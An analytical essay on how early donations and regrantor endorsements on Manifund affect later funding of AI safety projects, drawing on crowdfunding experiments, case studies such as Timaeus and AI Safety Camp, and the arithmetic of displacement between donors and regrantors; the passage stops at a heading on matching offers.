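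These two results suggest that evidence of quality is most useful to donors with the most money at stake, which fits the theory that large donors do most of the investigating. If this holds on Manifund, a detailed comment explaining an early grant should influence other large funders more than it influences people giving $50. That influence might take weeks or months to appear, which is a problem for a proposal with a deadline.

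### Early support given at random

On ordinary crowdfunding sites, projects that receive early gifts usually go on to raise more. Early and later donors may each have recognised a good project, or the later donors may have copied the early ones. The donation records look the same in either case, so they can't show which explanation is right.

*Success breeds success up to a point* (Healy, 2014) describes an experiment in which Arnout van de Rijt and colleagues picked 200 new Kickstarter projects that had no backers and donated a small percentage of the goal to 100 of them, chosen at random. The chosen projects were no better on average than the others, so any difference in later gifts had to come from the donation. Of the projects that received the donation, 70% attracted at least one other backer, compared with 39% of those that did not. The average number of later gifts was 2.49 with the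 donation and 1.11 without it.

A donation of about 1% hardly changes how much a project still needs, so being closer to the goal can't explain much of this. The most likely reason is that donors copy earlier donors, but an early donation might also make a project easier to find on the site or encourage its creator to promote it harder. None of these reasons depends on the project's quality, because the researchers chose the projects blindly.

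A first gift is usually some evidence in a project's favour, because it normally comes from somebody who likes the project. The later backers couldn't know that this one wasn't, so they weren't necessarily foolish, but the experiment shows that they didn't look closely enough to tell the difference.

The researchers then tested larger amounts on projects with goals of up to $5,000. Each project received nothing, 1% of its goal from one donor, or 4% from four donors.

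| Donation by the researchers | Projects that attracted another backer |
|---|---|
| None | 32% |
| 1% of the goal, from one donor | 74% |
| 4% of the goal, from four donors | 87% |

Going from no donors to one added 42 percentage points. The next three donors added another 13 between them, a difference too small to rule out chance.

They ran similar tests on other websites, and the result was weaker on the petition site Change.org. Adding a dozen signatures to a petition there raised the average number of later ones from 1.74 to 2.32, which was not statistically significant. *Success-Breeds-Success in Collective Political Behavior* (van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues, 2016) reports a second attempt with 400 petitions about economic inequality that the researchers wrote themselves. Each started with 5, 23, 41 or 59 signatures from real supporters. Among people who signed only one petition,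 the average number of new signatures rose from 0.47 to 0.81. The effect was real but tiny, since it took about 150 early signatures to produce one more.

The two sets of results can be reconciled because every petition in the second study started with at least five signatures. Van de Rijt and colleagues were therefore measuring the effect of adding to existing support, and could not have detected a jump between no signatures and one. They also kept the numbers low enough that popularity would not earn a petition a better place on the site, and they thought that signatures from friends or acquaintances would have a stronger effect than those from strangers.

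This gives Manifund applicants a reason to get a first offer on the page quickly, even a small one, and not to worry much about whether they have four or eight. The Kickstarter figures may not fully apply. Kickstarter backers normally get something in return, and many choose quickly among thousands of projects, while someone deciding whether to put $5,000 into AI safety research will usually read more than the list of backers. But Manifund's donors often know each other, and people may be more likely to follow an acquaintance than a stranger.

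### When earlier gifts reduce later ones

A newer study of a site whose rules resemble Manifund's found a small effect in the opposite direction. On DonorsChoose, American schoolteachers ask for money for their classrooms, and a project receives the donations only if it reaches its full target within four months. Tajali and Saboury (2025), in *Why give if others will?*, found that for each additional percentage point of the target a project had already raised, the next gift was smaller by 0.05 percentage points of the target. Gifts also grew slightly as the deadline approached.

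For a teacher asking for $1,000, this means a donor who arrives when the project is 60% funded gives about $25 less than one who arrives when it is 10% funded. Tajali and Saboury interpret this as free riding, in which donors who see a project doing well, or with plenty of time left, expect later donors to fund the rest.

Tajali and Saboury did not run an experiment. They argue that donors don't know how much a project has raised before they open its page, so the total they see when they arrive is as good as random. That is plausible for casual visitors but less so for people who follow a link from a teacher who is short of money. The effect of past gifts was also no longer statistically significant when they left out either first donations or projects with more than 40 gifts.

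It conflicts with the Florida result, in which more money in hand led to more and larger gifts. The results may differ because donors had different amounts to learn. A request for classroom books is easy to understand and the site checks the teachers, so donors learn little from earlier gifts that they can't see for themselves. They have much more reason to be unsure about an unfamiliar research centre. If this is right, a lead gift should help most when donors are unsure about a project, and may slightly discourage them when they already know it is good. Manifund has proposals of both kinds.

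Tajali and Saboury's model also predicts that donors become more likely to pay the whole remaining amount as a project nears its target. The two large gifts that brought AI Safety Camp's second appeal to exactly $20,000 and then exactly $40,000 look like examples of this, but one case is weak evidence.

### Crowds compared with experts

If later donors partly copy earlier ones, it matters whether crowds still choose good projects. The best-known comparison of crowd and expert judgement is Mollick and Nanda's *Wisdom or Madness?* (2016). They studied theatre because they expected experts and the public to disagree about it. Roberto's *Experts vs. Crowds* (2014) describes their sample of 120 Kickstarter projects, each seeking at least $10,000. Sixty had failed to reach their goal, 40 had just reached it and 20 had exceeded it. Mollick and Nanda asked 30 theatre experts to evaluate the same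 projects.

The crowd and the experts were "remarkably aligned", as Knowledge at Wharton put it. When they disagreed, the crowd had usually funded something the experts would have turned down. Mollick and Nanda found no difference in outcomes between funded projects that only the crowd had liked and those that both groups had liked. They concluded that crowdfunding can rescue good projects that experts would reject.

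A high rate of agreement between crowds and experts may only show that both are responding to the same features of a proposal. If each group were right about 70% of projects and made its mistakes independently, they would agree 58% of the time. If both were instead swayed by how polished the proposal is, and polish had nothing to do with quality, they might agree 90% of the time while each being right only half the time.

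The outcomes are only limited evidence on this. At most 60 projects had any, so a moderate difference between projects with and without expert approval could easily have gone unnoticed. Projects that the experts liked and the crowd rejected mostly didn't get the money, so nobody knows whether the experts were right about them. If projects with expert approval did no better than projects without it, then the experts' opinion added nothing to the crowd's, at least on the outcomes that Mollick and Nanda could measure, and agreeing with the experts is only weak evidence that the crowd judges well.

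Crowds are also unusually well placed to judge theatre, because the people who back a play might go and see it, so their support is itself some evidence that it will succeed. Manifund's donors know AI safety better than most Kickstarter backers know theatre, but they don't have this advantage. AI safety research is meant to benefit people who will never read the proposal, and it can take years to find out whether it was useful.

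Crowdfunded science is a closer comparison. In *Crowdfunding scientific research* (2019), Sauermann, Franzoni and Shafi studied more than 700 campaigns on Experiment.com, the largest site of its kind. The projects were mostly small, and many came from students and other junior researchers, who were more likely than senior scientists to reach their targets. Women were more likely to reach them than men. Researchers' earlier publications had little to do with whether they were funded.

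Sauermann and colleagues suggest that the crowd uses different criteria from traditional funding agencies, which doesn't necessarily make its judgement worse. A publication record may be a poor predictor of whether a student can carry out a $4,000 field study, and a senior scientist may turn to crowdfunding because other funders have already said no. Friends and relatives may also give regardless of a project's merits, and students may be better at asking them. The study measured whether applicants raised the money, not what they discovered, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

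Together, the two studies suggest that crowds agree with experts more closely when anyone can judge a proposal by reading it than when judging it depends on knowing the applicant's work. Manifund's donors are unusual because some of them do know the applicant's work, often from having worked with them. These donors can notice things that a publication list leaves out, but they are also more likely than a stranger to be friends with the applicant.

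## Whether public support on Manifund has informed later funders

Nobody seems to have repeated the Kickstarter experiment on Manifund. The evidence consists mostly of projects that regrantors backed early and larger institutions funded later. Manifund (2025) argued that public grants give a project "social proof", which helps it raise money and hire. That could explain the later funding, but the institutions may instead have found the projects on the site and judged them independently, liked the work that the first grants paid for, or not known about the grants at all.

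### Timaeus

Timaeus studies how structure develops inside neural networks during training. In 2023, the researcher Jesse Hoogland posted on Manifund the original proposal for six months of work.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Mid-2023 | Hoogland's team applies to SFF and to Lightspeed, a fast grant round, and posts on Manifund with no funding secured |
| End of July 2023 | Regrantors have committed $112,000 |
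| August 2023 | Four regrantors' grants reach $143,000, by Manifund's dating |
| October 2023 | The team launches as Timaeus |
| Late 2023 | SFF grants $455,000 |
| 2025 | Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, grants $2 million and $1.5 million |
| Mid-2026 | Timaeus merges into Resolution, which receives $160 million from Coefficient Giving |

Manifund has given conflicting accounts of which regrantor moved first. In a 2026 post, Manifund wrote that Evan Hubinger funded the project, and that Rachel Weinberg and Ryan Kidd added money because he supported it. *What we're funding (weeks 2-4)*, a Manifund newsletter from the summer of 2023, says Weinberg first offered to add 10% to what other regrantors gave, and Hubinger then took up the offer. The newsletter is more likely to be right, because Manifund wrote it at the time. If so, Hubinger's support didn't prompt Weinberg's offer,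 and the offer may have encouraged him to give.

Kidd, who co-directs MATS, did take Hubinger's support into account, citing Hubinger's endorsement and recent regrant when explaining a $20,000 grant. But Kidd also knew Hoogland from MATS, where Hubinger had been Hoogland's mentor. Kidd had read several of the team's posts and watched several talks but still didn't "entirely grasp the research direction". A later funder could therefore treat Kidd's comment as some extra evidence about the people, but hardly any about the science.

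In its Manifund proposal, Timaeus said it had already sent similar, broader requests to SFF and Lightspeed, so SFF did not discover Timaeus through the regrants. But the regrants came before SFF's decision and could have influenced it. Kidd wrote that SFF and Open Philanthropy seemed more reluctant than Manifund, or at least slower.

Hoogland thinks the regrants influenced Timaeus's later funding. *Reviewing AI safety regranting* (Richardson, 2025) quotes Hoogland as "pretty sure it played a significant role" in securing money from SFF and others, because funders could see who was backing the work and why. This is some evidence, since founders hear what funders ask about. But founders don't see how funders weigh the answers, and the quote comes from a post that promoted the programme. Richardson, who works for Manifund, thought Timaeus would probably have got the later money anyway. SFF doesn't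 seem to have published its reasons.

The evidence for an effect on timing is stronger. Hoogland said the money let the team start months earlier, and Kidd reported that they needed more within a week to hire another research assistant. In its October launch post, Timaeus described itself as funded by the Manifund grants and said it could use another $500,000. If SFF's evaluators looked at the project after that, they saw an organisation already at work, which would have been harder to show without the first $143,000. The money would have had much the same effect if the grants had been secret.

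Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) treats the regrants as if they had been an investment. Timaeus raised $599,700 in 2023, and Manifund credits it with 20% of Resolution's $160 million, or $32 million, which is 53 times as much. On this reckoning the regrantors' $143,000 has grown to $7.6 million, more than the whole regranting programme had spent. The result depends heavily on the 20%, since it would be $1.9 million at 5% and $19 million at 50%, which is roughly the share of Resolution's founding team that came from Timaeus. The larger problem is that the calculation counts all later money, whatever the reason for it, so a regrant that influenced nobody would score just as well if others were going to fund the project anyway.

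Although Timaeus had well-known early backers, its second appeal on Manifund raised $80,680 of the $670,000 it asked for, or 12%, according to Timaeus's *Final update and close-out (August 2026)*. The UK AI Security Institute, Coefficient Giving and SFF supplied the rest of what it needed to keep going. Timaeus had published numerous papers by the time Coefficient Giving made its large grants, so the regrantors' comments from 2023 probably had little influence on those grants.

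### The Shallow Review of AI Safety

The best-documented case is one of the smallest. In 2023 Gavin Leech and a collaborator worked without pay to summarize every live AI safety research project. In *Shallow review of AI safety 2024*, Leech (2024) asked for money to update the summary. A bare update would cost $8,000, and $17,000 would also pay for a polished report for policymakers.

Neel Nanda, a regrantor who works at Google DeepMind, paid for the $8,000 version. Chen was writing a forum post on Manifund's behalf about projects on the site that needed money, and said in it that Nanda's grant had arrived as he wrote. Kidd added $1,000. Matt Putz, who worked at Open Philanthropy, later commented that the foundation had learned of the project from the post and planned to recommend a $5,000 grant.

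Unlike in the Timaeus case, the later funder has said what happened here. Manifund claimed in 2026 that Chen's post led Coefficient Giving "to fund the rest". Coefficient Giving's statement confirms that the post led it to the project, but it didn't fund the rest.

| Source | Amount |
|---|---|
| Nanda (regrantor) | $8,000 |
| Kidd (regrantor) | $1,000 |
| Open Philanthropy | $5,000 |
| Other donors on Manifund, including one gift of $10,000 | $12,000 |
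| **Total** | **$26,000** |

Open Philanthropy supplied less than a fifth of the total. By the time Putz commented on the project page, Leech had already asked people to stop sending money, because a private donor had offered to cover the difference. Open Philanthropy may have told Leech about its plans before that. Leech put the surplus towards the 2025 edition.

Putz said that, like other commenters, he considered the review a valuable reference, especially for newcomers. Chen's post quoted Nanda's reasons for the grant. Those reasons may have influenced Putz, but he didn't say so and credited the post itself.

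Open Philanthropy might also have funded the review without Manifund if Leech had applied. Putz pointed out that the project was eligible for an open call already under way at the foundation. Chen replied that this hadn't been obvious. He had thought that Open Philanthropy preferred grants of $100,000 or more, that applying might take three hours to two days, and that a decision could take three months. Few people would go through that for $5,000, so a public page that funders browse can help small projects even if funders ignore who else has given. The same may apply to AISTOF, which has no open application. Manifund suggests that people seeking AISTOF funding consider posting a proposal on its site.

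Looking back, Richardson still endorsed the grant but reported that Nanda was less optimistic about it. The 2024 edition got about half as many upvotes as the first, and the report for policymakers never appeared because Open Philanthropy decided not to fund it. Nanda had also been reserved in his comment on the project page, writing that he was "not super convinced that a ton has changed since 2023" and was funding only the cheapest version. Anyone who gave because of Nanda's name without reading the comment would have missed those doubts.

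### Neuronpedia

Neuronpedia is a public tool for examining what happens inside neural networks. According to Manifund (2026), it got its first funding, $2,500, through the site in July 2023. It later received money from LTFF, AISTOF, SFF and OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants. DeepMind and Anthropic now use it.

Manifund gives no statement from any of those later funders, so the case rests on the order of events. The example is also weak because the first grant paid for a game, and Neuronpedia changed into research infrastructure afterwards. SFF or LTFF would have learned very little about the infrastructure from a favourable opinion of the game. Manifund says the proposal got the attention of regrantors, which may be true. But in the cycle that began in April 2025, the one clearly related regrant was $7,000 from Nanda to Decode Research, the group behind Neuronpedia, two years after the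 first grant.

Manifund lists Neuronpedia together with a $25,000 regrant to Joseph Bloom, an independent researcher who later worked with Neuronpedia's developers. Marcus Abramovitch made the regrant, and a few weeks later an individual donor gave $25,000 of their own money, which brought Bloom's project up to its minimum and let it go ahead. Manifund thanked this donor in its 2023 newsletter, but its 2026 account mentions only the regrantors. Nobody has said publicly whether Abramovitch's grant persuaded the donor.

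### What the successes leave out

Manifund chose its cases because they had turned out well. It asked an AI system to rank all its regrants in retrospect, then listed as its six top successes those ranked first to fifth and eighth. By June 2026, according to Manifund, regrantors had made 331 grants to 201 projects. If their support had no effect on other funders, but one project in 20 was good enough to raise a lot of money elsewhere anyway, about ten projects would still have done so, more than enough to fill the list.

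In one of the six cases, institutions gave before regrantors did. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for signs of scheming, received $335,000 from regrantors in the second half of 2023, after Open Philanthropy and SFF had given it $2 million. If either group learned from the other, the regrantors learned from the institutions. The newsletter and podcast ChinaTalk fits Manifund's argument better, because regrantors were its first outside funders and Coefficient Giving and others came later. But its subscriber count roughly doubled after the first regrant, to more than 50,000, and a later funder could see that growth without reading a regrantor's comments.

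To find out how much early support matters, we would need to know what became of the other 195 projects, and of similar projects that regrantors liked but didn't fund. Even then, it would be hard to separate the effect of the endorsement from that of the money. Manifund could separate them by keeping a random selection of grants private for several months, so that those grantees had the money but no public endorsement. It would be easier to ask later funders, when they make their decision, whether they had read the Manifund page and what they learned from it. The Putz comment answers part of that question.

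In *Austin's Scores*, Austin Chen looked back over a whole round of projects in which investors had bid for shares, and found that three projects accounted for almost all the value. As Chen recalled, one had looked very promising at the application stage, another too geeky, and the third like a scam. Chen thought the investors, Chen included, had been "not very" good at picking the winners. This was one person's impression, and the investors weren't regrantors, but it suggests that early backing is a poor guide to success when a few projects matter much more than the rest.

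### A round with 581 applications

The grantmaking.ai round of 2026 would be better for a comparison, because it has a record of the projects that didn't get money. The round offered successful applicants $5,000 to $50,000 each for work on reducing existential risks from AI, according to Manifund's *grantmaking.ai* page. Most of each application was public, anyone could comment, and the organisers set aside $100,000 for the best commenters to give out as grants.

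Reviewers endorsed 91 of the 581 applications, and 33 applications received money. The applicants fall into four groups if all 33 were endorsed and the organisers screened out no endorsed applications.

| Group | Applications | Reviewer's endorsement | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funded | 33 | Yes | Yes |
| Endorsed but not funded | 58 | Yes | No |
| Neither endorsed nor screened out | 347 | No | No |
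| Screened out | 143 | No | No |

In a year or two, someone could check how much each group had raised elsewhere. If the 58 had done much better than the 347, the endorsement might have helped them even without money attached. This wouldn't be a fair test, because reviewers presumably endorsed the better applications, which later funders might have liked anyway. The funded group should be better still. The numbers are also small, so if about 30% of endorsed applicants went on to raise money elsewhere, the success rates of the funded and unfunded ones would have to differ by about 20 percentage points to stand out from chance.

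The organisers published a retrospective on August 14, 2026, within weeks of the round closing, which was too early to see how applicants had fared with other funders. According to Manifund, they wrote that they had "many ideas for the future" but would need time to settle their plans. Lightcone Commons would be the obvious place to look for later funding, since it imports applications from grantmaking.ai, but it had not published the results of its first round by November 1.

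This comparison would need to avoid double counting, because the reviewers, Leech, Kidd and Abramovitch, have all been regrantors too. If one of them endorses an application and later gives it a regrant, the two public signs of support come from a single judgement.

### What donors to AI Safety Camp relied on

Most Manifund proposals never attract a large institution, and their next funder is someone reading the comments. Twelve donors commented on the page for AI Safety Camp's eleventh edition, and the table sorts them by what they relied on.

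| What the donor relied on | Donors | Amount given |
|---|---|---|
| Having taken part in the camp | 8 | $6,250 |
| What other people had written | 2 | $1,500 |
| A general impression of its record and cost | 1 | $1,000 |
| Sympathy with the cause | 1 | $10 |
| An independent evaluation of the camp | 0 | $0 |

These 12 people gave $8,760, about a fifth of what the appeal raised. The donors who made the two large gifts had the most reason to investigate, but they left no explanation on the page for others to learn from.

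The former participants offered the most new information. One who had led a project doubted that a more selective programme would have accepted them, and said that two members of their team had since switched to working on AI safety. Another thought that without the camp they would have entered the field at least a year later, and that the European AI standards their organisation works on would have been much weaker. Six more people wrote about taking part but had no donation shown beside their names. One had joined just after a law degree, worked on copyright transparency under the EU's AI Act, and was about to move to Brussels for a policy job. A funder could check claims like these, but they leave out participants who drifted away and can't show whether the camp is better than the alternatives.

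Only one donor, who gave $1,000, came close to a general assessment. This donor believed the camp was the cheapest way to produce AI safety researchers, but called the view "largely based on vibes and not explicit calculation".

Chen, Manifund's founder, also gave $1,000 "to signal support", according to Ellen's page for the eleventh edition. He had no inside knowledge of the camp's quality, didn't know the organisers or many participants, and was mostly deferring to what he had read online. His reasons for not donating much more included doubts about the projects that aim to stop AI development. His explanation shows that he likes the idea of rewarding a programme with a long record, but someone who sees only his name and the amount could easily mistake the donation for an expert's verdict.

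Much of the support on the page relies on the same testimony. A donor who offered $500 credited the strong comments from former participants and the proposal's case for the camp's past impact. Ellen had copied one of those comments into the proposal, which also quoted the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who praised the camp "by all accounts" and added that everyone said it was great. A reader who treats the participants, the proposal, Mowshowitz, the $500 donor and Chen as five separate reasons to give is probably counting some of the participants several times, which is the mistake that information cascades encourage.

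Donors to the tenth edition wrote less. Isaak Freeman, who had made regrants earlier in 2023, gave first, "without any in-depth evaluation", because the camp seemed worth a seed grant and some publicity. Ellen thanked Freeman for "daring to be a first mover". The grant showed that somebody wanted the camp to continue, and Freeman was honest about how little else it showed. But the next visitor would have seen a regrantor's name in the list of offers, and the random gifts on Kickstarter suggest that people respond to a first gift without asking what it means.

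When Chen approved the tenth edition for payment, he wrote in the Manifund comments that he found the proposal compelling and that a few people he trusted were vouching for the organisers. Two other commenters said little more than that bringing people into AI safety is a good use of money. Only one commenter described taking part in the camp. Ellen also directed readers to notes on the camp by Abramovitch, a regrantor, but these were in a grantmakers' channel on Discord that most visitors to the page would never see.

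### What a conditional offer can rely on

The $500 donor shared Chen's confusion about the other funders but thought the offer was safe because it depended on other people giving about 30 times as much.

This is sensible up to a point. If good projects reach their minimum more often than bad ones, a donor whose money moves only when a project reaches its minimum will back a better selection of projects. But the minimum measures how much money is pledged, not how many people judged the project worth funding. This appeal depended on the two large gifts, so the donor's reassurance came from one or two people whose reasons nobody else knows. They may have examined the camp closely, or they may have been impressed by the same comments as everyone else.

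The offer also added $500 to the total that other people saw. If many donors are waiting for one another's approval in this way, a project can reach its minimum without anyone deciding that it is good. The $500 donor avoided misleading people by explaining the condition in the comments.

### When the usual funders have declined

AI Safety Camp's lack of institutional funding was itself a signal to donors. Chen asked whether the camps had been getting worse, as Habryka had argued, or the organisers had just become worse at fundraising. If experienced grantmakers have looked at a project and passed, small donors may be left mostly with projects that informed people rejected, a problem economists call adverse selection.

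Ellen answered that funding had always been erratic. He considered the third and fourth editions the weakest, yet LTFF gave $85,000 the year after them. Linda Linsefors, the other organiser of the earlier editions, added that money had been scarcer for everyone in AI safety since FTX collapsed, and that LessWrong was also short of money even though it had not got worse.

Lucius Bushnaq, who took part in the sixth edition and gave $5,500 to the eleventh, went further. As he understood it, most people had told the organisers before the first edition that AI safety training programmes were unnecessary. He said funders had stayed sceptical for various reasons ever since, while the results kept being very good. He was inclined to ignore the sceptical funders because they had repeatedly been "wrong in the same direction".

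Bushnaq is right that several refusals based on one mistaken assumption should count as one. The early objection also looks weaker now that funders support many training programmes. But his argument assumes that the camp's results were excellent, which was the point in dispute, and he judged them partly from his own career. Funders had not always opposed the camp either, since LTFF had paid for earlier editions.

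SFF resumed its support in 2025, after public donors had paid for two editions. That could mean the donors were right about the camp, that they kept it running until money was easier to get, or that SFF's evaluators had changed. Neither SFF nor the camp seems to have said that the Manifund donors influenced the decision.

A rejection from the 2023 Lightspeed round or from grantmaking.ai's round is also weak evidence against a project, because neither had enough money for every project its evaluators thought worth funding. Lightspeed drew about 600 requests, and one evaluator identified $15 million to $20 million of grants that met the usual standard but expected to distribute only $5 million to $10 million. Nearly two-thirds of the applications that grantmaking.ai's reviewers endorsed received no money.

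Some funders hold back because they expect others to pay. In 2023 Manifund noticed "funding chicken" among its own regrantors, with each waiting for someone else to fund a project. Kidd gave PIBBSS, a research programme, exactly its $25,000 minimum, partly to give other donors time to consider it, and gave another project $2,000, partly to leave room for others. So a small regrant doesn't always mean the regrantor was only mildly enthusiastic. One commenter on Manifund's post about Timaeus had read that SFF's evaluators were less likely to support a project if they thought Coefficient Giving would. A refusal for that reason would be a sign that the project was strong.

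Regrantors can help later funders by saying why a project lacks other funding. When Nanda gave $60,000 to Asterisk's fellowship for AI bloggers, he wrote that the existing system had missed it and that there was "not adverse selection in funding this". ChinaTalk's regrantor, Joel Becker, explained that philanthropists avoided China partly because they lacked expertise and partly for political reasons. Later donors can check explanations like these, but they can't tell from a lack of funding alone why the usual funders stayed out.

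## Giving to a project directly or through a regrantor

Donors who can't tell why the usual funders avoided a project can leave the choice to a better-informed regrantor or to the better-informed managers of a pooled fund. They lose some control, but less than they might think, because a regrantor's decisions also affect what a direct gift achieves.

### The case for delegating

Manifund argued for delegating giving decisions when it launched regranting in 2023. Donors to global health can follow GiveWell, which researches charities in detail, but donors concerned with the long-term future faced what Manifund called "a mass of opaque, hard-to-evaluate research orgs". A regrantor who works in the field may already know the applicant, or know whom to ask. Manifund's 5% fee on a $1,000 gift equals one hour of a donor's time at $50 an hour, and few people could assess a research group that quickly.

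EA Funds, which runs pooled funds for donors in the effective altruism community, goes further and argues that most individuals would achieve more by giving to a fund. Individuals tend to hear about organisations that are good at publicity, which are often those that least need more money. This argument is weaker for Manifund, where anyone can browse obscure proposals, but donors still can't browse projects that nobody has proposed yet. Grantmakers also create new grants, for example by headhunting founders, as Hazell (2026) points out in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, but somebody with $1,000 can't do much of that.

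It is less obvious why donors should prefer a part-time regrantor to a professional grantmaker. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026 now more than ever* argues that many people's first $100,000 of grants will beat a professional's last $100,000, because most people in a field know of a few good opportunities that others have missed, while a professional has by then funded the best ones they know. Manifund also said in a draft of its 2025 announcement that regrantors can give grantees advice and introductions, while staff at large funders are responsible for hundreds of grants.

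Peter Favaloro, who made technical AI safety grants at Open Philanthropy, agreed that a staff shortage had held back the foundation's grantmaking, but said that when it looked for what it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent projects that were ready to fund. Both claims could be true, because a foundation would struggle to find opportunities that only an applicant's colleagues know about.

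Grantmakers also disagree about whether the work should be a full-time job. In August 2026 Caleb Parikh, who led the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), wrote in EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that full-time grantmakers have too little contact with the work to form deep views about it. LTFF had relied on people who, like regrantors, spent most of their time doing research or running organisations. EA Funds gave LTFF's replacement a full-time team because it thinks a full-time leader was the main reason its Animal Welfare Fund had done well. But the successes it cites are an ambitious strategy and a lot of money raised, which show little about whether the grants were better.

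### The case for choosing directly

Supporters of delegation accept that some donors may do better by choosing projects themselves. Manifund says regranting may not suit people who have strong views about which projects are best and want to spend time evaluating them. EA Funds accepts that some well-connected donors may find better opportunities than it does. This case for giving directly is stronger for donors who have seen several projects up close. Former participants in AI Safety Camp, for example, know the camp but may know nothing about the other proposals competing for their money.

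Direct donors can also support work that institutions avoid for reasons unrelated to its quality. Parikh wrote that some of LTFF's most exciting grants, such as those to individuals, companies or work close to policy, had created legal or reputational risks for the charity that housed the fund, and that over time this had limited what he was willing to consider. According to Manifund's funder bulletin, the company that runs SFF's grant rounds did not go ahead with some applications that SFF's evaluators had recommended in 2026, and it does not want to support work that would inflame public debate about AI.

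Private donors don't have an institution to protect, although Manifund must still approve the grant. Regrantors have some of the same freedom. Two of them, Austin Chen and Joel Becker, backed Holly Elmore's campaign for a moratorium on frontier AI, though the project received only $5,310.

Some people in the field urge individuals to give to lobbying groups because research already has plenty of institutional money. This argument may be weaker now, as *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that large sums were going into elections. Grantees can't spend Manifund money on political campaigns, so donors who accept the argument would mostly have to give elsewhere.

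A third argument is that AI safety depends on too few funders. Hazell estimates that 30 to 60 people worldwide make the field's grants. The 13 funders in Manifund's bulletin expect to give a total of about $1.85 billion in 2026, more than half of it from Coefficient Giving. Some of these funders also share donors. In SFF's main round for 2026, Jaan Tallinn funded $34.1 million of the grants and Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient Giving's main donor, funded $29 million. Both are also funding Lightcone Commons.

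Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that both men's wealth depends heavily on AI companies. He asked roughly five people with relevant knowledge how likely those companies were to lose about 80% of their value within two years. One mentioned an estimate of 10% but would have guessed higher. Private donors would protect the field from such a crash only if their own money came from somewhere else. Many of Manifund's best regrantors have worked at AI companies, and the shares that let them fund their own grants would lose value in the same crash. Individuals also give too little to replace the institutions. They can keep a particular project running, but Manifund expects to move only about $8 million this year.

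### What each route asks of the recipient

Manifund expected most regrants to begin with a conversation and take less than two weeks after that. A public appeal usually takes much more work, since the applicant has to find donors, answer critics and keep reminding people of the deadline. If an AI Safety Camp organiser on $7,000 a month spent half a month on an appeal, their time would cost $3,500. That is 8% of what the appeal for edition 11 raised, and most of the $4,276 that all the small gifts raised over three appeals.

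Applying to institutions takes time too. *We're building grantmaking.ai* describes applicants filling in slightly different forms for five funders and repeating the same information to each by email. A Manifund page can replace some of this work, so the effort of making one isn't wasted even if few individuals give.

Public fundraising also makes it hard to plan. Balsa Research, a small policy nonprofit outside AI safety, usually brings in about $100,000 a year. In 2025 it received $280,000, which let it hire a full-time analyst in May 2026. In its appeal, reprinted in *Giving Tuesday* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Balsa said it needed $250,000 to carry on mostly as it is and hire an editor. Its usual income would cover 40% of that.

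Institutional money can be just as unreliable. LTFF gave $5–6 million a year until 2024 and $1.2 million in 2025, then closed. EA Funds argues that unreliable funding discourages people from starting organisations, because they have to weigh months of uncertain fundraising against a safe job. Fifty donors giving $500 each can fund the same six months of work as one regrantor giving $25,000, but the applicant has to persuade 50 people again when the money runs out.

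### Where a donor's $1,000 really goes

Displacement happens when a gift replaces money that another funder would have given. Suppose a project still needs $40,000, and a regrantor may fill whatever gap remains. A donor gives $1,000. If the regrantor fills the gap, they pay $39,000 instead of $40,000, so the project ends up with the same total and the donor's $1,000 in effect goes to whatever the regrantor funds next. Otherwise, the project ends up with $1,000 more than it would have had.

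| | q = 0.2 | q = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total for the project without the gift | $8,000 | $36,000 |
| Expected total with the gift | $8,800 | $36,100 |
| Extra money for the project | $800 | $100 |
| Money freed for the regrantor's next choice | $200 | $900 |

At q = 0.9, the donor has done nearly the same thing as adding $1,000 to the regrantor's budget, perhaps without meaning to. This matters a lot to donors who chose the project because they disagree with regrantors' taste, but not much to those who trust the regrantor.

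The freed money probably gets spent. When regranting began, a commenter worried that regrantors might not use their budgets, and Manifund admitted the regrantors were giving more slowly than it had expected. In the latest cycle, they spent $2.0 million of a $2.1 million budget, according to Manifund.

If the project is instead a proposal that is $40,000 short of its minimum and nobody else is interested, it gains nothing from the donor's $1,000 offer unless the offer changes the regrantor's mind. If the regrantor fills the gap, the offer frees $1,000 of the regrantor's budget. If not, the proposal lapses and the donor gets the money back.

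A gift might change q. In the first example, each percentage point that a gift adds to q is worth $390 to the project (1% of $39,000). If a $1,000 gift raised q from 20% to 23%, the project would gain $1,170 on top of the $800. If the regrantor decided that the project had enough support and q fell to 18%, the project would gain only $20. The experiments on lead gifts suggest that q is more likely to rise when the regrantor doesn't yet know the project well.

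Donors can only guess at q, because a Manifund page lists offers but not what regrantors plan to do. *We're building grantmaking.ai* notes that outsiders can't tell a fully funded project from one that desperately needs $30,000. A wrong guess can lead to a worse donation. Suppose a donor thinks a dollar is worth 100 cents in this project, 60 cents in the regrantor's next choice and 80 cents in the donor's own second choice.

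- If the donor knows that q is 0.2, giving to the project is worth $920 and they should do it.
- If they know that q is 0.9, it is worth $640 and they should give to their second choice, which is worth $800.
- If they think both are equally likely, it is worth $780 on average, so they give to their second choice.

In the last case, a project that had little chance of a regrantor's money loses a gift the donor would gladly have made. If the donor knew q before deciding, their $1,000 would be worth $860 on average.

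Regrantors have reasons to keep quiet about their plans, though. If one announces that they will fill any gap, other donors can reasonably leave them to pay for everything. Announcing a fixed amount, such as "I will give $20,000 and no more", would be more useful because it tells other donors that their money will count in full. *My grantmaking strategy for surviving superintelligence* describes the kinds of project one grantmaker wants to fund. Donors can use it to guess which projects that grantmaker is likely to fund, but it doesn't give an amount for any one proposal.

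Lightcone Commons deals with the problem by having funders who want the same project split its cost in proportion to the amount each is giving away. If one funder is giving away $10 million and another $50,000, and both want a $40,000 project, the smaller one pays about $199. Small funders therefore don't have to guess whether the large one would have paid anyway, and the large one gains nothing by waiting for others to pay.

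Regrantors can displace larger funders. Manifund tells them to look for projects in their own networks that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) hasn't heard of, because neither Manifund nor its donors want to "funge against OpenPhil dollars". If Coefficient Giving would have funded a project with 90% probability, a $40,000 regrant frees an expected $36,000 of Coefficient Giving's money. More broadly, an essay by Abraham Rowe, listed on the EA Forum's *Funding Strategy Week 2025* (2025), argues in its title that a programme's overall cost-effectiveness "often matters less than the counterfactual use of its funding".

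### Matching offers

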